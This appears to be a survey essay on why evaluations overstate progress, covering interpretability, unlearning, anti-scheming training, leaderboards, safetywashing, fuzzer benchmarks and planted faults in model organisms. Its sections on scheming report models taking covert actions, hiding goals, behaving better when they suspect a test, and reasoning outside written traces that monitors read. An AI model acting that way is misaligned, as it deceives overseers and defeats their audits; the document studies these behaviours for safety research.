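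Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that no single experiment had changed his mind. He cited several failed attempts at practical tasks, other known defects in SAEs, and successes that were mostly in narrow settings or in discovery, where a researcher doesn't know what to look for. If SAEs were a great advance, he argued, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. Both sides agreed that SAEs can suggest hypotheses. A probing benchmark can't measure that, because its concepts are chosen in advance. Auditing games come closer to measuring it, and on AuditBench SAEs had one clear success but did worse than simpler tools overall.

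### Interpretability in late 2026

The DeepMind team stopped giving priority to basic research on SAEs in 2025. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could test directly. Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks in full, and now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey's practical reasons are that Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, and that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

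Anthropic's newer tools produce text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other has to reconstruct the activation from the description. On an auditing benchmark, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the faulty model's training data. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the only team without this data had failed.

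Tools that turn activations into text can produce fluent descriptions that are as persuasive as a neat heatmap, but the training does not directly reward true descriptions. The team therefore checked its main findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, these tools now support some of Anthropic's monitoring but are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

Some researchers still hope to explain neural networks fully. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. SAEs are meant to separate those concepts. If Cammarata is right, researchers could study most neurons directly, and the poor results of SAEs would be weak evidence about interpretability in general.

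### Has the knowledge gone?

A developer may want a model to lose some of its knowledge, such as private data or information useful for making weapons. Retraining from scratch without the material is expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the trained model instead. Benchmarks usually check that the adjusted model fails questions on the unwanted topic and still answers others.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Unlearning works well by this measure. The paper's own unlearning method lowered one model's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

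Such a score doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped showing it. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks. Standard tests keep the topics to forget and the topics to retain in separate questions, and some of the changes linked the two. In some cases the supposedly forgotten information was still accessible, and in others the model did much worse on knowledge it was meant to keep than the original benchmark had suggested.

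Deeb and Roger (2024) tested for suppression more directly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They assumed an attacker who has the model and already knows some of the removed facts, and measured how many of the others the attacker could recover. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, so any the attacker recovered must still have been in the model. For knowledge from the model's original training, the attacker recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

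Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning is more durable when the model learned the facts in a short extra round of training. Some benchmarks teach facts this way. In TOFU, for example, researchers first train a model on facts about 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of those authors. This design gives testers full control over what the model knows, but it may make unlearning methods look more effective than they are on the knowledge developers worry about.

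Two newer approaches have held up better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed dangerous material from the data before training. Their models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as models protected after training by existing methods, although they could still use such information if someone supplied it in the prompt. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then trained a fresh one to imitate its answers. Knowledge that the first model never shows is unlikely to reach the second. In experiments with small models, this was about as robust as retraining on filtered data and used less computing power. Both approaches need far more computing power than a quick adjustment to a finished model.

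### Training models not to scheme

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Nobody can observe this directly, so in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They taught models written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting.

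A model could pass a test that resembled its training by learning what to do in those situations, so Schoen and colleagues used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 scenarios, that differed from the training tasks. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar situations, where the jailbreak defences and SAE probes had mostly failed.

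In a harder test, the researchers first trained a hidden goal into a model and then applied their method, which only partly removed the goal. Further red-teaming still found misbehaviour. The 0.4% figure does not predict how often the model would act covertly in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke covert actions.

### When a model recognises the test

The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing their alignment. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this suspicion makes covert actions rarer, and concluded that it might explain part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%. Unlike a SAT solver, which performs the same whether or not its formula comes from a competition, a language model may behave better during a test than outside it.

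Researchers can try to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a study that Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes as an influence on his team's change of direction. The model did well on alignment tests but often remarked that they looked like tests. When the researchers weakened the internal patterns linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This technique, called steering, did badly on AxBench, but prompting could not easily have replaced it here, because telling the model to ignore the possibility of a test would raise that possibility.

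Counting such remarks will also miss suspicions that a model does not write down. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If researchers repeated the 2025 experiment on these models, a drop in remarks about testing could mean either that the models suspected a test less often or that they wrote down fewer of their suspicions.

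## Why do flattering benchmarks persist?

Harder tests have lowered the scores of image defences, chatbot filters and interpretability tools, yet researchers keep publishing results from easier ones. Most known causes are compatible with good faith. Researchers choose their own tests, compare their work with weak competitors, follow the habits of their field and report the results that look best. The clearest measurements of these effects come from fields outside AI safety that have enough similar papers to tally.

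### Scores in the inventors' own papers

Biologists use a laboratory chip to measure chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA, and statisticians have invented dozens of methods for cleaning up the raw data. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) looked for pairs of these methods that researchers had compared at least twice, first in the paper that introduced the newer method and later in work by people who had invented neither. Some of those people were promoting a third method, but they had no reason to favour either of the pair.

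In the inventors' papers, the newer method did better in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. In the neutral papers it did better in 49.5 of 77, or 64.3%, with ties counted as half. That figure would be about 50% if new methods were no improvement, so there has been some real progress. The gap between 64% and 95% is a rough measure of the inventors' optimism. Many papers contain several tests, and when Buchka and colleagues counted each test separately, the figures were 83.2% and 61.2%. So inventors do report tests in which their method did worse, but they nearly always report that it did better overall. An earlier survey in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* found that papers often reported a new method as better than existing ones and never as worse.

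Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, they ignored the size of each win, and the person who recorded the results knew which papers were neutral. But they describe a plausible way for the bias to arise without dishonesty, in which researchers look for a bug when their own method does badly but not when a competitor's does.

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested four methods, two for each of two tasks. They reproduced the results in each method's paper, then ran the method on the data from the other paper on the same task, against that paper's competitors and with its scoring. Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's tests.

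One of the three was PINSPlus, which sorts cancer patients into groups that may need different treatment. On its inventors' 34 data sets, it found groups with significantly different survival in 25 and clearly beat its three competitors. On the ten data sets from the other paper, it was among the three worst methods by the same measure. The original 34 data sets had included the same ten cancers, and PINSPlus had succeeded on nine of those. The main difference seems to be how each team had prepared the data, which few readers would think to question.

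NEMO, the method that held up, came from a team that reused the tests from its earlier comparison of existing methods. The team had therefore made most of its testing choices before it could know which ones would suit NEMO.

SFMEB, a method for finding genes whose activity differs between two groups, ranked first in 13 of 15 settings in its own paper and last in 17 of 24 in another paper. An error in its inventors' code had made some competitors look better than they were, so the original paper understated SFMEB's lead in some settings. Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the four teams chose its tests to flatter its method, but they can't rule it out. They think some of the drop in performance in such cases has innocent causes, because inventors know how to set up their own method and design it for the kind of data they work with. Four methods are too few to show how common the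 problem is.

### Racing a slow opponent

An inventor can also win by choosing a weak existing method as the comparison, or baseline. Engineers use computers to solve the equations that describe moving fluids, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

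The network was often faster but less accurate. A standard solver can also save time by giving up accuracy, for example by dividing the fluid into fewer, larger cells. If researchers compare a less accurate neural network with a solver on its most accurate setting, most of the speedup may come from the difference in accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim point out that a solver on a less accurate setting could likewise be far faster than the same solver on a more accurate one. In other articles, researchers compared their network with a solver that was inefficient for the problem.

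McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines, and in seven cases the standard solver won. Three of the ten show how much the results could change:

| Published claim for the neural network | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

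The articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements, so a reader who looks for the most impressive results will tend to find less reliable ones. McGreivy and Hakim decided for themselves which baselines were fair, and they mostly reproduced highly cited work on simple problems, so the seven-in-ten figure may not apply to the whole field.

They also estimated how often researchers leave out unfavorable results. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of neural network, are known to be much slower than standard solvers at this task. In a random sample of 60 articles about them, only 7 compared their speed with a standard solver's anywhere, and 5 did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. The two groups studied similar equations, so the most likely explanation is that researchers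 report speed when it makes their method look good.

McGreivy and Hakim blame both good intentions and bad incentives. Machine-learning researchers may not know which solver is best for a given equation, and people who want to find uses for machine learning are less interested in reporting where it fails. Their careers may also depend on its success. AI safety has had at least one similar case, in which much of the early success of sparse autoencoder probes came from comparing them with a weak baseline.

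### Habits that reviewers let pass

Peer reviewers could reject papers with weak tests, but they often share the habits of the people they review. Research on fuzzers, which test software with random inputs, shows how long such habits can last after someone points them out.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. Nearly three-fifths seemed to compare single runs, although a fuzzer's results vary by chance between runs. On one program, a single run of the fuzzer AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while a single run of its successor, AFLFast, found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, AFL typically found 400 and AFLFast about 1,250, reversing the ranking.

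Many papers also counted crashes, although users care about bugs and one bug can cause thousands of crashes. Fuzzers try to remove the duplicates automatically. Klees and colleagues checked 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's method had classed as unique, and found that nine corrections to the program stopped all the crashes. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs.

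Fuzzing researchers widely cite the guidelines published by Klees and colleagues, but *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) reviewed evaluations from leading security conferences and found none that strictly followed all the recommended practices. In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues studied 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023. They found that 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Another 15% used a common test with five runs or fewer, which may be too few to detect a difference. With three runs per fuzzer, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, and in two of those ways every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. Even a perfect separation therefore happens by chance 10% of the time, so it can't meet the usual 5% standard.

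Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight papers that had caught their attention, and could not fully confirm the claims of any. One had won a Distinguished Paper Award for a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose how it changes the input. When they replaced the algorithm with random choice, they found no statistically significant difference. The paper's reviewers could not have seen this because it compared whole fuzzers, a problem Hooker described in 1995.

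In another of the eight, the researchers claimed seven vulnerabilities in modern browser engines. The engines' developers had rejected all seven reports, six of them before the paper's submission deadline. Reviewers probably couldn't look this up, because authors usually hide the report numbers to stay anonymous.

### Twenty-seven private models

Inventors can't choose the tests on a public leaderboard, but a company may still be able to choose which of its results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a chess-style rating for each model.

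*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company then made one model public, which ranked second.

Even if all 27 versions are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will on average be above their true level. To measure such differences, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

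LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but an AI company that can pick the best of 27 noisy scores benefits from the noise.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much testing multiple versions raises a score. In one place, Singh and colleagues give the gain in their simulation as about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another as about 50 points from 20. LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

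The two identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 if these are the usual 95% margins. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. By this rough calculation, luck may initially add more than LMArena estimates when a model has few votes, but probably far less than 100 points.

A company also gains if the versions really differ. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues reply that the version visitors to the site like best may not be better at anything else. When they trained a model partly on data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a language model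 as judge, so the gain might be smaller among real visitors.

LMArena also says that any company may test several versions and that its policy has been public since March 2024. This answers the complaint about favouritism, but the discarded scores remain unpublished. Simon Willison, a software blogger, criticised the site's first reply for ignoring this, because hidden scores encourage companies to keep trying until a version does well. Some of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they also have an interest in the dispute.

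### When a better model looks like a safer one

Some researchers have used Chatbot Arena as a measure of alignment, since a model that people prefer is presumably doing what they want. But people also prefer models that know more and reason better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how many safety benchmarks have this problem. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
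2. They calculated the weighted sum of these scores along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. If *B* is the table of scores and PC₁ the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the table.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order.

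For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models that know more than their supervisors | 88.8% |
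| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Following human preferences | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks they examined were closely linked to general capability. If a company trains a larger model without changing its safety training, the model's scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA will probably rise, and the company can present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They suggest that companies do it to appear responsible and that researchers do it to attract grants. People may also count work as safety research simply because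 a well-known safety team did it.

One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The text of its ambiguous questions doesn't contain the answer, so a biased model may fill the gap with a stereotype. For comparison, BBQ also includes questions whose text does contain the answer. Scores on these have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

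Sometimes the choice of formula is enough to produce the link. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Take two models:

- Model A is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
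- Model B is right 95% of the time and always says it is 99% sure. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.99² ≈ 0.05.

Model B gets the better score because it is right more often. On a general-knowledge test, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with performance on the Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with a measure of calibration error alone.

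### Can a benchmark linked to capability still measure safety?

A safety benchmark can measure something that matters even if its scores improve with capability. If larger models give fewer false answers about medicines, patients who rely on them are safer, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability. They conclude that researchers should spend their limited time on problems that larger models won't solve anyway, and that companies should not take credit for safety work when they have only built a more capable model.

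Their method also compares different models, while someone who invents a safety technique usually wants to know what it does to one model. If a researcher trains the same model with and without the technique and the TruthfulQA score rises by ten points, differences between small and large models can't explain the gain. The same applies to the Brier score when researchers compare calibration techniques on a single model. Ren and colleagues agree that comparing results on one model is sound in principle, but say that later papers tend to ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

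A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. Random scores would have no correlation with capability. Scores on WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, have a strong negative correlation with it, because models score better by knowing less. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 cannot design a weapon. Nobody could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on WMDP, but a company could get an excellent score with a model that knows nothing.

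Correlations from a few dozen models are also imprecise. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 40% among 26 models is compatible with true values from about 0% to nearly 70%. For a measured correlation of 80%, the range is narrower, from about 60% to 90%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how unstable correlations from smaller samples can be. It examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model decides whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. One measure, the share of harmless records that the model recognises as harmless, had a correlation of 85% with general knowledge among the first nine models tested, but only 16% among 20 models. On the same 20, a measure that also counted the unsafe records had a correlation of 71%, so whether R-Judge looks like a capability test depends on which score a researcher reports.

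### Tests that share a label

Ren and colleagues' question is part of a broader one about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to. One way to check is to compare tests that are meant to measure the same thing. If two thermometers both measure temperature, they should agree on which of two rooms is warmer.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 AI benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks of the same capability mostly ranked models in similar orders. Agreement was much weaker for safety, where correlations were often near zero or negative among benchmarks that were supposed to measure bias, refusal of harmful requests or the detection of unsafe content. The study also predicted models' answers to individual questions. For safety benchmarks, the predictions were noticeably better with a separate trait for each benchmark than with one trait shared by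 all benchmarks with the same label. This made less difference for capability benchmarks.

Two bias tests can rank models in nearly unrelated orders without either test being bad, because "bias" may cover several separate problems. A model that does badly on one test may well do better on the other, and its developer can publish the second result and truthfully call it a bias test. Teams that vote on a competition's benchmarks, as in VNN-COMP, have a similar opportunity.

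### What easy benchmarks are good for

Easy benchmarks also persist because they have legitimate uses. A new idea usually starts as a rough program, and Hooker feared that researchers would abandon good ideas that did poorly in early comparisons. A small, favourable test can show that the idea works at all. McGreivy and Hakim likewise think that losing to a strong baseline should not by itself get a paper rejected. The inventor only has to avoid claiming that the method is already better than the alternatives.

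A researcher can learn more when a method fails an easy test than when it passes. McGreivy and Hakim report that physics-informed neural networks often fail to find a reasonable solution even to simple problems, which is a good reason to doubt them on harder ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found a programming error when an attack on an image defence failed to find mistakes they had planted.

Researchers also keep old benchmarks to compare new results with earlier ones. Schloegel and colleagues found that 26 of the 150 fuzzing papers they reviewed used LAVA-M, a set of programs with artificial bugs that researchers now consider too easy to find. Some of the recent papers included it only for comparison. A fixed set makes it harder for inventors to choose programs that favour their own tool, but a high score on LAVA-M is weak evidence that a fuzzer finds more real bugs.

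Developers also need easy tests to catch regressions, which are faults that an update introduces into working software. Suppose a company's chatbot filter blocks all 500 messages on a list of old jailbreaks, and a new version lets 30 of them through. The company learns within minutes that the update broke something, and can repeat the test after every change. But a perfect score on that list would mislead readers if the company published it as the filter's success rate.

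## Do failures on artificial test cases predict failures in real use?

The main objection to stress benchmarks is that a tool's customers will never meet such cases. Chip makers don't use solvers on pigeonhole problems, and programmers don't write code that crashes only when four bytes of a file equal one particular number. How strong this objection is depends on what the tool's builder claimed.

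### A wrong proof and a failure rate

A claim of soundness covers every case within a tool's stated limits. If a checker reports that a program cannot crash and it can, the claim is false, however strange the program. The average-pooling error that SoundnessBench exposed with artificial networks would also have produced wrong ranges for any customer's network with overlapping windows. A tool's builder can dismiss a failure on a strange case only if the case falls outside limits stated in advance. Astrée's stated limits, for example, exclude programs that request memory while running.

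A failure rate is an average, so it depends on which cases go into it. Suppose cases fall into types, the tool fails on a fraction *f*₁ of the first type, *f*₂ of the second and so on, and these types make up shares *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on of a customer's cases. The customer's failure rate is then:

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

A bug finder that misses 10% of simple bugs and 70% of complicated ones will miss 16% of all bugs on a benchmark where 90% are simple, but 52% in software where only 30% are simple. A buyer who knows the mix in their own software can correct for the difference, provided that the benchmark's complicated bugs are as hard to find as real ones. They can't correct for a type of bug that the benchmark leaves out.

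An attacker trying to get past a chatbot filter will send the type of message the filter handles worst, so a type that is rare in ordinary use can still account for most successful attacks.

### Small hard formulas and large easy ones

Failures on hand-built SAT formulas poorly predict the size of problem a chip maker can solve. The smallest formula that no solver could solve in 2011 had 141 variables, but modern solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021).

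Solvers may exploit a kind of structure in industrial formulas that appears when each variable is drawn as a dot and a line joins any two variables that share a clause. In many industrial formulas the dots form clusters, called communities, with many lines inside each cluster and few between them. A solver may then be able to work out much of one cluster without guessing about the others. In a random formula the lines are spread across all the dots, and Spence's generator shuffles its variables for a similar effect. The 2021 study split communities into smaller communities and measured the structure at each level. These measurements correlated strongly with solving time, and a program that used them distinguished easy industrial formulas from hard random or crafted ones with very high accuracy.

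Communities alone don't make a formula easy, though. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proved that formulas with good community structure are still NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all of them would give a fast method for every SAT problem. For example, if you add thousands of small, separate groups of easy clauses to a hard formula, almost every line lies inside a small cluster, but the solver still has to deal with the original formula. Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas designed to imitate industrial communities, and concluded that real industrial formulas may have other helpful structure that the imitations lack. As of 2021, no known measure both predicted solving time well and came with a mathematical guarantee for a large share of industrial formulas. A chip maker therefore can't be sure from such measurements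 that a new formula will be easy.

Results carry over to some extent among practical formulas. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that CDCL solvers lead on application formulas from fields as different as hardware checking, planning and cryptography. When the competition ranked solvers separately on random and industrial formulas, users could look up the results for the type they needed. A single score for a track that mixes types averages over them, with weights that change with each year's submissions. The winner may therefore solve fewer formulas than the year before only because the new set contains more of the hard types.

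A failure on a crafted formula is still useful if we know its cause. CDCL solvers struggle with pigeonhole formulas because they can't count, so they will probably also struggle to prove that a school has too few rooms for its timetable.

### How LAVA inserts bugs

Testers of bug finders can make a more direct comparison, because they can put artificial bugs into programs that also contain real ones. LAVA (2016), short for Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition, inserts bugs in four steps:

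1. It runs a program on a sample file and tracks where each byte of the file goes.
2. It looks for bytes that the program hardly uses, so that changing them does not affect what the program does.
3. At a point in the code that the run passed through, it adds an instruction that corrupts the program's memory if those bytes equal a particular number.
4. It tests that a file with the right number triggers the bug and that ordinary files cause no crash.

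LAVA inserts bugs into programs, so testers know where each inserted bug is and how to trigger it. But Klees and colleagues report that LAVA-M, the best-known set of LAVA programs, has a few dozen bugs in each of three programs and more than 2,000 in the fourth. A fuzzer's total therefore depends mostly on how many bugs it finds in the fourth program.

The trigger also gives fuzzers a shortcut, because the four-byte number it requires is stored in the program. A fuzzer that tries numbers at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion per attempt of guessing it. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 24-hour runs the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs. When given a list of the constants in each program, it found 655. Such a list would help much less with real bugs, which usually depend on calculations with several parts of the input.

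To make the bugs more realistic, Bundt and colleagues extended LAVA so that a trigger could combine three input values, for example *xy* − *z* = *C*. Several fuzzers avoided the added difficulty by setting two of the values to 0 or 1. If *x* and *y* are both 0, the condition becomes −*z* = *C*, and the fuzzer again has to find only one value.

### Real bugs in the same programs

Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 83 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained at least 50 previously reported real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

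This result makes the real bugs look harder to find than they were. Most of them show up only with a memory-error detector that the researchers had not switched on. Seventeen were in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic, and needed command-line options that the tests did not use. In a separate experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four real bugs in file, another of the programs, which identifies file types.

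The position of the bugs is better evidence that inserted bugs differ from real ones. In these three programs, 172 of the 204 inserted bugs lay at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. LAVA can insert bugs only along the path of a sample run, so they tend to be close to easily reached code. Two of the real bugs in `file` needed no special detector, but to trigger either one, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions beyond the easily reached code. Fuzzers had already been running on `file` for years, so the easy real bugs were probably gone. In a new, untested program, real bugs may be much more like the inserted ones.

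Because the fuzzers found no real bugs, the study can't show whether they would rank the same on real bugs as on artificial ones. *Magma* (2020) put 118 real bugs back into newer versions of seven programs so that fuzzers could be ranked on them. According to *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh and Herrera, 2026), the benchmark distinguishes between reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug and detecting that something went wrong. Without this distinction, a bug that a fuzzer triggers but doesn't detect would look the same as one whose code it never reaches. A developer can use the results to decide whether a fuzzer needs to explore more of the program, make better guesses or use a better detector.

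Collections of real bugs have their own bias, because someone had to find each bug first. Bundt and colleagues warn that these collections may favour tools similar to the ones that found the bugs. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) similarly points out that if most of the known bugs are in the code that reads input files, the ranking will favour fuzzers that test that code well over fuzzers that get deeper into the program.

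### Static analysers on 192 vulnerabilities

Static analysers look for faults by reading a program's code without running it. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested six of them on 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 real software projects. Studies with artificial bugs often report detection rates of around 80%. On the real vulnerabilities, the rate depended heavily on what counted as a detection:

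| What the tool had to do | Best single tool | Best combination of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at least one affected function | 53% | 70% |
| Flag at least one, with the right class of fault | 30% | 43% |
| Flag every affected function | 36% | 57% |
| Flag every one, with the right class of fault | 20% | 31% |

The scoring in the first row is lenient, because a tool gets credit even if it flagged the function for the wrong reason. The combinations also flagged about 15 percentage points more of all functions, so people have more code to check by hand.

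In an earlier study, the analyser Infer found 79% of the vulnerabilities in Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs. When Lipp and colleagues tested it on real vulnerabilities, it found a far smaller share and was among the three weakest tools. Flawfinder, which only searches for suspicious patterns such as calls to risky functions, found more than Infer while flagging about as many functions. We can't attribute Infer's whole drop to the difference between artificial and real bugs, because Lipp and colleagues had to use a 2018 version of Infer and the two studies covered different classes of fault.

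There is probably no fixed rate for converting scores on artificial test cases into scores in real use. In an exercise with both existing and injected bugs, NIST (2023) found that the effectiveness of static analysers varied significantly with the test case, the class of bug and its complexity. Injected bugs remain attractive because real ones are scarce. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) argues that collections of real bugs are of limited use for comparing the share of bugs each tool finds, while an automatic method can inject many bugs into any program the tester chooses.

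### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant faults in language models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning is narrow when all the examples concern one topic, and that topic can then affect everything the model does.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models before and after narrow finetuning. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five words or word parts and translated the result into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary", although the web texts were not about baking. They gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With the clues and five questions to the model, the agent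 got the general idea for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 questions and no clues.

The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, because a model can do better on narrow training data if it represents the topic all the time. When they removed the trace, the three models they tested did worse on the training data, and two of them did better on ordinary text. A tool that compares activations may therefore do well on planted faults because of how researchers planted them.

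Adding unrelated text to the training data can make a planted behaviour harder to find, but not reliably. When the data contained equal amounts of unrelated text and the original training text, no agent averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means it had learned nothing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports eight comparisons using activation oracles, which describe a model's activations in words. Adding unrelated data made the planted behaviour much harder to find in two comparisons, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

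Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely between methods, and the method that made one habit easiest to identify was often not the easiest for another. Habits were often among the hardest to identify when the researchers mixed them into data from a model's original training. They were also hard to identify in models that learned them only by imitating another model's answers. The activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with an average of 41.1% in the directly trained models.

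### When planted faults are harder to find

Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined some of the less-used AuditBench models, which had been trained on documents about an invented chatbot. When given other texts to continue, the models mentioned that chatbot or its invented developer in 15.2% of their continuations. In a reply to the post, independent researchers said that a tool designed to surface such leaks had helped an auditor detect 73% of AuditBench's planted behaviours, more than any other tool tested so far. They warned that a deceptive future model would not leak in this way, so the result may be weak evidence of the tool's value in a real audit.

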